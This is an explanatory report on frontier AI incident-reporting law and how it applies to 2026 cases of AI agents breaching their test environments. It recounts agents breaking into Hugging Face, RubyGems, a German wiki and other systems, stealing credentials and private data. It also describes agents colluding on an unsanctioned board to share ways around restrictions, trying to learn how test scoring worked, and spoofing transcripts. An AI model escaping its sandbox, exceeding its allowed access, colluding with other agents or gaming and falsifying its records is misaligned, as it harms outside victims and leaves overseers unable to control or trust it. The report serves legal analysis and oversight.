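# Evaluation and incident reporting rules for frontier AI, and how they apply when an autonomous agent breaches its environment

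## Who regulates frontier AI developers, and what the rules ask of them

Frontier AI regulation governs companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. It consists mainly of the European Union's AI Act, California's statute and the other US state laws that follow California's. These laws require developers to examine their models for dangerous abilities, publish how they manage the risks and report serious incidents to a public authority. California's statute took effect in January 2026, the EU could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models before August 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

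Legislators had already passed all four laws when, in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had attacked three organisations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Both companies were testing their models at the time. The laws' drafters had mostly pictured accidents involving deaths, injuries or failing infrastructure. Whether a break-in by a model under test is reportable, and to whom, therefore depends on wording written mainly for those accidents.

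### Models, agents and test environments

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The same model can write software, answer medical questions and plan a journey. Capability is hard to define in a statute because nobody knows it for certain before testing, so legislators use the number of arithmetic operations that go into training as a proxy. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains. California uses the same figure. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" from 10^25 operations. A frontier developer is a company that trains a frontier model, as defined by each law's threshold.

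On its own, a model only produces output, usually text. It becomes an AI agent when someone gives it tools and lets it take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it, and the model uses the result to write the next command, perhaps hundreds of times over. According to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. Half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments, and most of those could act for themselves, for instance by browsing the web or controlling a computer.

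Developers train and test agents in a test environment, or sandbox, made up of the computers and network they intend to confine the agent to. For a hacking test, the sandbox might hold a mock company network with planted flaws. An environment breach happens when the agent acts on systems outside the sandbox. Developers confine the agent with ordinary technical measures, such as firewall rules and a disabled internet connection, and people make mistakes in setting these up. In Anthropic's case, a misconfiguration had left supposedly isolated environments with live internet access, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*.

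Developers train released models to refuse dangerous requests and add separate filters that block some of what gets past the refusals. When they test for dangerous abilities, they often switch off some of these safeguards so that they can measure what the model is able to do. If a company tests whether its model could break into a bank with every safeguard on, the model refuses and scores zero, which doesn't show whether it has the skill. The company needs to know that because safeguards fail. Users find phrasings that get around refusals, and a thief who copies the model's weights (the numbers that hold what it learned in training) can retrain it to stop refusing. Testers therefore measure what the model can do unhindered first, then separately test how well the safeguards hold.

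Testing uses the version of the model most willing to attack something, often with hacking tools and an instruction to use them. The sandbox alone must then prevent harm that several layers of protection would help prevent in a released product. Matias and Zhang fault OpenAI for running a security evaluation without enough protection to keep its models out of another company's systems. A model may therefore be most dangerous before its release, yet several legal duties are triggered by release. The engrossed text of the Illinois bill, for example, does not count giving a model to an outside party mainly for evaluation as deployment.

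### Four separate duties

The law distinguishes between evaluating a model, publishing a safety framework, reporting an incident, and submitting to an outside audit or inspection. News coverage of the 2026 incidents tends to conflate them, but a company can satisfy any one of them while failing another.

Evaluation means setting a model tasks and scoring the results to find out what it can do and how it behaves. Its purpose is to reveal dangers while the developer can still hold the model back or add protection. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told journalists in Lisbon in November 2026 that the AI Act requires developers of very capable models to have external experts test them. She listed monitoring the model after its market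 launch as a further obligation and mentioned incident reports separately.

A safety framework is a public document describing a company's procedures, which outsiders can hold the company to. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), New York requires it to explain how the developer identifies and reduces serious risks, protects the weights of unreleased models and governs itself internally. The framework covers the developer's models in general, and the company must also produce a shorter transparency report for each new or substantially changed model. According to National Law Review's guide, every frontier developer must produce the basic transparency report and report incidents, but only large developers, which the law identifies by revenue, must have a framework. A young laboratory with a very large model and little revenue could therefore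 have to report an incident to New York without ever having been required to write a framework.

An incident report notifies an authority after something has happened. It is needed in addition to evaluation because some abilities and kinds of misuse appear only after release. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined reporting in nine American industries, including aviation and pesticides, and identified two purposes: learning how to prevent a repeat of the accident, and holding someone accountable for the harm. They found that few systems achieve both, because people hesitate to volunteer their mistakes to a body that can fine them. The US aviation regulator addresses this problem by running at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, from pilots to technicians. New York, by contrast, requires frontier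 AI developers to report incidents to the office that supervises their compliance, and backs the requirement with financial penalties. This suits accountability, but it is unclear whether it will also produce candid accounts of what went wrong.

Audit and inspection are for checking what the company has claimed. Illinois will require large developers to retain an independent third party each year to audit their compliance, the first state to do so, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The law firm Cooley describes the change, in Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that the processes work as intended. An auditor of this kind could finish the job without running a single test on the model. Inspection by a regulator goes further. The AI Office,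 the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, can demand documents and obtain access to a model in order to evaluate it, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports. ("Provider" is the AI Act's word for a company that develops a model and places it on the market.)

The four duties make most sense as parts of one design. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of California's law, describes a dilemma in which regulating too early may entrench bad policy, while regulating too late leaves people exposed. California trusts the companies, which hold most of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives public bodies the means to verify their claims. On this view, the law for now mainly produces evidence for better laws later. If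 the companies supply most of that evidence, however, public bodies can verify only as well as the information they receive allows. *Trust but Verify* says that California still has to strengthen its evaluation capacity and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

Evaluation and incident reporting are separate duties. An environment breach that falls outside the reporting rules may still show that the developer evaluated its model carelessly. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the AI Act exempts some research activity, but that the 2026 incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

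### What a reporting law has to settle

Every law on incident reporting has to specify which developers and models it covers, what events trigger a report, and when the reporting period begins.

Coverage usually depends on training compute, and sometimes on revenue and territory. New York's act covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out that California's act is not expressly limited to developers based there, so it may bind companies elsewhere. A compute threshold is simple to apply and spares small firms, but it misses some dangers from smaller models. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that copies itself from one device to the next, and that it could change its strategy as it spread.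 Matias and Zhang find this more concerning than the escapes from test environments. Models that run on local machines are usually far below the frontier threshold, so regulators enforcing a law aimed at frontier developers would probably never hear of such a worm from the model's developer.

Terms from safety science can help define what triggers a reporting duty. Wei and Heim describe a sequence that starts with a hazard, which is a flaw in the system. Exposing the flaw to the outside world creates a situation, which may lead to a near miss, where harm was possible but did not occur, or to a harm event, where it did. In a hacking test, the hazard could be an open firewall port, and starting an agent behind it would create the situation. It would be a near miss if the agent got out but was stopped at the first login page, and a harm event if it destroyed a stranger's data. A legislator can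 place the trigger anywhere in this sequence, but an early trigger brings in more paperwork along with more lessons, while a late one limits reports to disasters.

The rules are hard to apply when an agent enters somebody's servers and leaves without doing lasting damage. The owner may regard the entry itself as harm, but a statute written around injuries may not cover it. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research institute GovAI, reports that Californian officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, while OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. The notification does not prove that EU law required one, because companies sometimes report as a precaution.

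The reporting deadline can run from when the event happens, when the developer learns of it, or when the developer concludes that it qualifies. In New York, according to Infobae's account of the regulator's website, it runs from when the company determines that an incident occurred or knows facts that reasonably support believing so. Under the second condition, a slow internal inquiry doesn't postpone the deadline once the company knows such facts.

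The reporting clock starts only when a company learns of an incident, which gives it little reason to look for one. Incidents can go unnoticed because agents work fast and leave long records that few people read. Matias and Zhang write that once OpenAI's breach became known, developers looked for similar incidents and found some at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Virkkunen said that the Commission receives incident reports but lacks the full picture, because companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing, and that it has learned of some cases from the press.

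### Where the rules stand in December 2026

The table lists the main instrument in each of ten jurisdictions. Several of these jurisdictions have other laws, such as rules on cybersecurity or personal data, that can apply to the same event.

| Jurisdiction | Main instrument | Binding? | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, rules for general-purpose AI models | Yes | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
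| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | Yes | 1 January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act | Yes, once in force | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) | Yes, once in force | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| US federal government | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | No | 29 September 2026 |
| United Kingdom | No frontier AI statute; the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement | No | November 2023 (institute founded) |
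| Australia | Guidance for AI Adoption | No | October 2025 |
| China | Interim Measures for generative AI services | Yes | 15 August 2023 |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Yes | 22 January 2026 |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act | A statute, but without penalties | 1 September 2025 (fully in force) |

A "yes" in the third column can mean very different things. China's measures require service providers to open complaint channels for users and report illegal content, according to Wei and Heim. Those duties are quite different from reporting that an agent has broken into a server. The EU's AI Act is binding, but the Code of Practice that many developers use to show compliance with it is voluntary. The EU's dates apply only to part of the act. An amending package has delayed the separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing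 AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

Enforcement has barely begun anywhere. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers (lawyer Andreas Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January, but a spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. New York opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November.

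In the United States, federal law could still change the state rules. Federal measures so far are largely voluntary, and the bills in Congress that would make audits and incident reports compulsory have not become law, according to Tam's survey of American requirements, *United States*. One of these bills, the FRONTIER Act, would in its original form have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in areas that include incident reporting. Its Democratic co-author, Representative Lori Trahan, released an outline on 19 November that would let more protective state laws survive, but she has not yet released a full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her Republican co-author has not signed on to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).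 With Democrats about to control Congress and a Republican in the White House, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls the scope and timing of any federal law uncertain. For now, state law determines whether a developer in the United States must report an escaped agent.

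## The agent incidents of 2026 and the facts that decide whether they are reportable

In each of the known incidents of 2026, the measures meant to confine an AI agent failed, and the agent acted on someone else's systems. Whether the developer has to report such a breach depends on whether it had released the model, what harm the agent did and where, and when somebody at the company noticed. Who ran the test also matters, because an outside company may hold the records the developer would need for a report.

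### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two of its models when agents built on them reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a US company. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August dates the escape to 8 July and the compromise of Hugging Face's live systems to 11–13 July. Hugging Face published its own timeline on 27 July (noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 2026). *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The two companies' starting dates may refer to the same hours, because 02:28 UTC on 9 July was still the evening of 8 July in California.

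According to OpenAI's report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the worker processes that handle datasets at Hugging Face, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also altered a private repository, but the change never reached the live service. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no sign of tampering with public models or datasets and left open whether the intruder had reached customers' data. OpenAI's later report partly answers that question, saying the agents copied rows from private datasets, placed some private data in public repositories and downloaded a private file from a user's account.

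The agents also used someone's account at another storage service to hold stolen credentials and attack files, and they broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal says its own platform was not compromised. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* says OpenAI eventually reported limited use of four accounts on outside services.

Most of the damage came from an internal research model that only a few OpenAI staff used. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI's first statement called the model "pre-release", but the August report says that OpenAI did not intend to release it. The difference could matter under a law that treats a model being prepared for market differently from a research prototype.

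The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale. One of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face production worker, and others read or copied rows from private datasets, in one case into a public dataset. So even a law that covers only released models would apply to part of the incident. OpenAI could argue that customers never had access to the version under test, which ran with reduced safeguards. Whether that version is a different model or the same model with different settings is both a legal and a technical question.

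Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it disclosed the attack and went to the police five days before OpenAI's public statement, without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July an alert warned OpenAI of unusual activity on its internal research systems. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the breach. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its agents were probably involved, and told the public on 21 July.

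OpenAI had missed earlier signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which drew on the same technical report. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On that date, other agents used Hugging Face users' credentials to create a repository on the site. OpenAI considers this unrelated to the July attack. After an alert on 27 June, the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline and resumed hacking tests on 7 July, the day before the escape.

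None of these signs establishes that OpenAI knew before 20 July that its agents had harmed Hugging Face, so 20 July is the best-supported start date for a deadline that runs from knowledge of harm. If the deadline instead ran from the first reason to suspect an escape, it could have started in May.

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises. According to noze's summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged over 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents were apparently trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. The summary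 also reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed, which suggests that an agent's own records may be unreliable evidence for a regulator.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also restricted the investigation to events between 7 and 13 July. It therefore provides no independent account of what OpenAI's staff saw in May and June, which is the evidence most relevant to when the company should have known.

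### RubyGems

RubyGems is a public library of code for the Ruby programming language. In May, newly created accounts flooded it with junk and malicious packages, and RubyGems closed registration for four days. A member of its security team called this a "major malicious attack". A board member of Ruby Central, the US non-profit that runs the service, described a "coordinated spam-publishing campaign", according to Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack* (2026).

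Four months later, on 11 September, researchers from the Nightingale Collective, a non-profit that looks for traces of runaway agents online, attributed the attack to OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that hundreds of packages had "oai" in their name or author field, and that the agents had opened 49 of the same files as the agents on a German-language wiki. OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own and said they had used RubyGems to reach the internet for "benign tasks", apparently during a training run, according to The Standard's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*.

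The agents were doing tasks such as writing reports and filling in spreadsheets. Nobody had asked them to hack anything, so precautions reserved for hacking tests would not have covered them. The researchers refer only to "internal OpenAI agents", and OpenAI's statement names no model, so it is unclear whether a released model took part.

Accounts of the scale differ, partly because the count grew. Early reports first mentioned 120 packages removed, then more than 500 uploaded. The researchers later counted over 2,000. Most accounts give 11 May as the start, but TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* gives 5 May. Punto Informatico's *Agenti di OpenAI hanno attaccato RubyGems a maggio* reports that the agents published another 88 packages after registrations reopened, up to 18 June.

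Accounts of the damage also differ. The agents ran their own code on the servers of RubyDoc.info, a related documentation site, and tried to steal keys that would have let them publish under other people's names. RubyGems reviewed its systems and found no evidence that the theft succeeded. The researchers say they can't rule out that it did, because RubyGems confirmed that the method could work under certain conditions. TechRadar attributes the researchers' report to RubyGems, but RubyGems said it could not determine whether AI agents had made the packages.

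The researchers understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told the service it was responsible for the attack. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, suggests that either OpenAI could not find the attack in its own logs, even after the other incidents, or it knew and chose not to say. If a reporting deadline runs from when a company learns of an incident, the period would have started only in September in the first case, but could already have ended by then in the second.

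### A German-language wiki and an Australian health portal

DseWiki is a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. OpenAI's agents used it as a message board to share answers to their tasks and ways around OpenAI's restrictions. They first tried to edit a group of such wikis on 11 May and first succeeded on 24 May, according to tbreak (2026). A moderator noticed on 2 June and began deleting the posts. In the week from 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits, and after a pause they returned for the last time on 1–2 July, according to a timeline by Willison.

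Researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who heads Nightingale, traced the edits to OpenAI in late August and published their findings on 4 September. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter) reports more than 15,000 edits. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own.

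The date when OpenAI first knew is harder to establish. Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that officials had learned of the incident weeks before publication and kept quiet. The researchers had also seen OpenAI employees visit the site repeatedly after the episode. OpenAI said that it had disclosed relevant incidents and that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down on 22 June, when the edits stopped, but the edits could also have stopped because a training run ended on schedule, without anyone noticing the wiki.

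The stronger evidence is that the agents were doing ordinary research tasks. One backup page had a name referring to data on American construction wages, and Willison likens the work to the RubyGems agents' search for public documents. Ars Technica's report suggests instead that the agents were probably taking a hacking test. The researchers also found attempts to tamper with the site itself, which Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, called attempted hacking. OpenAI disputed that description.

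The direct damage was modest. According to Reuters, the site's operator spent hours cleaning up. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, said OpenAI had not contacted him. He lives in Austria, so at least one affected person is in the EU. Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had left unauthorised messages on at least ten other sites, while Fortune (2026) put the number at 12. The researchers regard all these counts as incomplete.

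An incident in June involved a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until 10 September. A health insurer's records are far more sensitive than a programmers' wiki, so whether the incident is reportable depends mainly on whether the agents reached any patient's data or only the portal's public pages.

### Tests run by outside evaluators

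Anthropic disclosed its cases on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's statement on Hugging Face. It had reviewed about 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests dated back to April and involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September.

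The size of the review helps explain why nobody had noticed the break-ins. If each one took up only a handful of runs, a spot check of a thousand runs would probably have missed them all, though the evidence was there for anyone who searched systematically. The tests stretched over months, and a model that is public by the time of disclosure may have been unreleased when it broke in, so a regulator would have to establish each model's status on the day of the break-in.

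Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all attributed agent escapes to a misconfiguration by Irregular, a company that tests models for developers. Google also had a case at Irregular. The developer supplies the model and the evaluator sets up the environment, so one mistake by an evaluator can affect several competing developers.

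Dividing the work between a developer and an evaluator also complicates any reporting duty. The reporting laws are aimed mainly at developers, but the evaluator may see the escape first and have the better logs. If the evaluator does not notice the escape, or its contract does not require it to tell the developer promptly, the developer may not know enough to file a report. A developer could also argue that the evaluator caused the breach, which may affect who pays for the damage but does not change the fact that the developer's model broke into the victim's systems.

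In July the UK government's AI Security Institute had incidents in its own test runs. According to Dubach, OpenAI has said that incidents involving the institute and Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face attack. When a public body runs the test, it may learn of an escape before the developer does. The authority responsible for incident reports may still not hear of it, particularly if that authority is in another country.

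### OpenAI's training run of 20 September

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run bypassed the limits on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and, by 25 September, had published a report and announced a broader pause, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government sites.

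A question to a chatbot probably harmed nobody, so a law that counts only completed harm would not cover it. But it was a failure of confinement similar to the early signs before the Hugging Face attack, and this time OpenAI acted within days.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Event | Discovery | Disclosure | Model released? | Who ran the test or training | Harm and place | Who found out first |
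|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 8–13 July | Hugging Face: by 16 July; OpenAI: 20 July | 16 July (victim); 21 July (OpenAI) | One yes, one no | OpenAI | Loss of credentials, private data and code at a US company | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI: RubyGems | From 11 May (or 5 May) to 18 June | Attack in May; link to OpenAI in September | 11 September | – | OpenAI | Four days without sign-ups at a US non-profit's service; attempted key theft | RubyGems, then outside researchers |
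| OpenAI: DseWiki | 24 May to 2 July | Spam on 2 June; link to OpenAI in late August | 4 September | – | OpenAI | Hours of clean-up on a wiki with a host in Austria | The moderator, then outside researchers |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | June | – | Government told 10 September | – | OpenAI | Government health portal, Australia | – |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Review of about 141,000 runs | 30 July | Two named models and one internal model | Irregular | Break-ins at three organisations; malicious package on 15 systems | Anthropic |
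| Meta and Google | – | – | – | – | Irregular | – | – |
| UK AI Security Institute | July | – | – | – | The institute | – | – |
| OpenAI: training run | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September | No, still in training | OpenAI | A question to an outside chatbot | OpenAI |

The harm in these cases was mostly to property and confidentiality. The accounts describe no deaths or injuries, and the clearest interruption of a service was the closure of sign-ups at RubyGems. This is partly because most of the agents were working to obtain information or a better score, and damaged other people's systems in the process.

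Discovery was often late. OpenAI took 12 days from the start of the escape to link its agents to the incident at Hugging Face. No one publicly attributed the RubyGems attack for four months, or the wiki activity for about three. The Medicare incident happened by the end of June at the latest, and the Australian government heard of it at least ten weeks later. The run of 20 September is the clear exception, and it came after OpenAI had promised closer monitoring.

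Outsiders sometimes knew about an incident before the developer did, or at least before the developer said anything. Neither side could have written a complete report alone, because Hugging Face and RubyGems knew they were under attack but not by whom, while OpenAI had the records that could have identified the attacker.

The list of known cases is almost certainly skewed toward publicly visible activity. Nightingale found the RubyGems packages and the wiki posts because the agents had left them in public, often under names that pointed to OpenAI. An intrusion into a private company's servers becomes known only if the victim detects it or the developer searches its own logs, as Anthropic did.

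## Whether the EU AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate their models and report serious incidents. Before the AI Office considers how much harm the agents did at Hugging Face, it has to establish that OpenAI was such a provider for each model involved. The model must be capable enough, OpenAI must have placed it on the EU market, and the transition period for older models must not apply. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released publicly on 9 July 2026, fairly clearly meets these conditions. The internal research model that did most of the damage probably doesn't, and in October 2026 the Commission and some lawyers disagreed publicly about whether the Act covers such models anyway.

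### Is it a general-purpose model with systemic risk?

The *EU AI Act* (2024) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. According to the European Commission, an AI agent will typically contain such a model and will also count as an AI system, because it usually has some form of interface. The duties discussed here apply to the model, so they don't depend on the software OpenAI wrapped around it for a test.

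Article 51 singles out models with "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes a model has these capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. A common estimate of this total is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens comes to about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Doubling the parameters raises the total to 1.8 × 10^25, which is above it. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

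Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so the notice can be due while the model is still in training. The provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the Commission decides. Releasing the model under an open licence does not remove the systemic-risk duties, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

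The threshold dates from 2023. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. A higher threshold would mostly help smaller providers. It would have to rise a long way before the flagship models of OpenAI or Anthropic fell below it.

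### Has the provider placed it on the EU market, and when?

Placing a model on the market means "the first making available" of it on the Union market. Making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. The provider's location is irrelevant. The definition sets no minimum number of customers, so a restricted release to a handful of European companies could qualify.

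A release in the United States alone would not place a model on the EU market. The US government heavily restricted the distribution of Anthropic's Mythos model abroad, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, negotiated for months before it could test the model, according to an AFP report in Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026). Lending a model to a public agency for testing does not look like commercial supply. A model could therefore be on sale in America for some time before the AI Act treats it as on the EU market.

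The date a model is placed on the market also decides whether the transition period applies. For models placed on the market before 2 August 2025, the Act applies only from 2 August 2027, according to the European Commission's AI Act help desk (2025). GPT-5.6 Sol came out eleven months after the cut-off, so it appears to get no extra time.

One complication is that, under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training on bulk data. Anything the same provider later does to that model is part of the same lifecycle and does not create a new model. A provider that retrained an old base model and released the result in 2026 might therefore claim that its "model" had been on the market since before the cut-off. That would be odd, because the rules would be delayed longest for the most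 recent and most capable version. OpenAI would still have to show that GPT-5.6 Sol shares its pre-training run with a model it was already selling in the EU before August 2025.

### The exclusions for research and testing

Two paragraphs of Article 2 exclude research from the Act. Article 2(6) excludes any system or model that a developer both builds and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", for as long as that remains its only purpose. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model, but only until the provider places it on the market or puts it into service.

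A third exclusion, which gets less attention, is in the definition of a general-purpose AI model, which leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". On a literal reading, an unreleased research prototype is not legally a general-purpose AI model, however much compute went into it.

Recital 25, in the copy of the Act at artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains the exclusion by saying that the Act should support innovation, respect the freedom of science and not undermine research and development. (Recitals explain a law's purpose and guide its interpretation, but they create no duties.) The recital extends the pre-release exclusion to product-oriented research, so the Act does not cover a company's testing of a planned product until the model is put into service or placed on the market. *Internal Deployment of AI Models and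 Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes product-oriented research as falling within the Act, but this is true only after that point.

Apollo Research's narrow reading of Article 2(6) is better supported. The Act doesn't define scientific research, so Apollo borrows a definition from EU chemicals law, where the term covers controlled work at laboratory scale that isn't aimed at developing a product. Apollo's examples include models built to study how models work internally, and "model organisms", which researchers use as experimental subjects. A research model that OpenAI also uses to improve its commercial models wouldn't qualify, because research must be the model's "sole" purpose.

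Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as temporary testing of an AI system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check conformity with the Act. That describes a deliberate trial, such as a hospital trying out a diagnostic tool on consenting patients. An agent did reach Hugging Face's real servers, but OpenAI had meant its agents to stay inside a simulated environment, so the escape was an accident on OpenAI's part rather than a trial. The definition also concerns AI systems and conformity checks, which fits high-risk products much better than hacking tests on a general-purpose model.

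### The whole lifecycle and internal use

The exclusions seem to clash with what the Commission says about a model's lifecycle. Arab48 reports that Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, has defended the Act by saying that its rules cover the lifecycle of models. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), the memorandum behind Apollo Research's summary, notes that the Code of Practice calls for measures "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before the model reaches the market. Signatories promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. They also promise to have a safety framework in place before release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

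Pistillo separates the question of what a provider must do before releasing a model that the Act covers from the question of whether the Act covers a model that the company only ever uses internally. The lifecycle provisions address the first question. A company that releases a model must be able to show that it evaluated the model and dealt with its risks beforehand, so the duties extend to the months before release. Article 2(8) still has an effect under this reading, because a company that abandons a model before putting it into use never owes those duties. The early notice under Article 52 is hard to reconcile with this reading, since it can be due before anyone knows whether the model will reach the market.

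The second question is open. California's law expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and the AI Act has no such sentence. Pistillo finds four ways of reading internal use into Article 2(1):

- A company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system "for own use in the Union".
- Making a system available to the developer's own business could count as placing it on the market.
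- A company that uses an AI system is a "deployer", and the Act covers deployers located in the EU, which could include a foreign developer's European staff.
- The Act covers foreign providers and deployers when people use the system's output in the EU.

All four depend on some link with the Union. If OpenAI's staff in San Francisco use an internal model and the results stay there, none of them obviously applies. They also concern AI systems, whereas the duties to evaluate and report systemic risks apply to models. For models, Article 2(1) mentions only placing on the market.

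Apollo Research relies on Recital 97 to fill this gap, reading it to mean that a provider's own model counts as placed on the market once the provider builds it into an AI system. The recital also requires the provider to make the system available on the market or put it into service, so the requirement of use in the Union still applies. It exempts models used in purely internal processes if the process is not essential to a product or service for third parties and does not affect the rights of natural persons. The Commission's guidelines likewise count internal use as market placement when it is essential to such a product or service or affects the rights of people in the Union.

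Those conditions could decide whether the Act covers an escaped agent. OpenAI's agents copied private data and downloaded a private file from a user's account. If the user were European, the AI Office could argue that OpenAI's internal process had affected a person's rights in the Union and that the model therefore counted as placed on the market. The argument is a stretch, because the drafters were probably thinking of uses such as screening job applicants. But nothing else in the text comes as close to making coverage depend on what a model does to outsiders.

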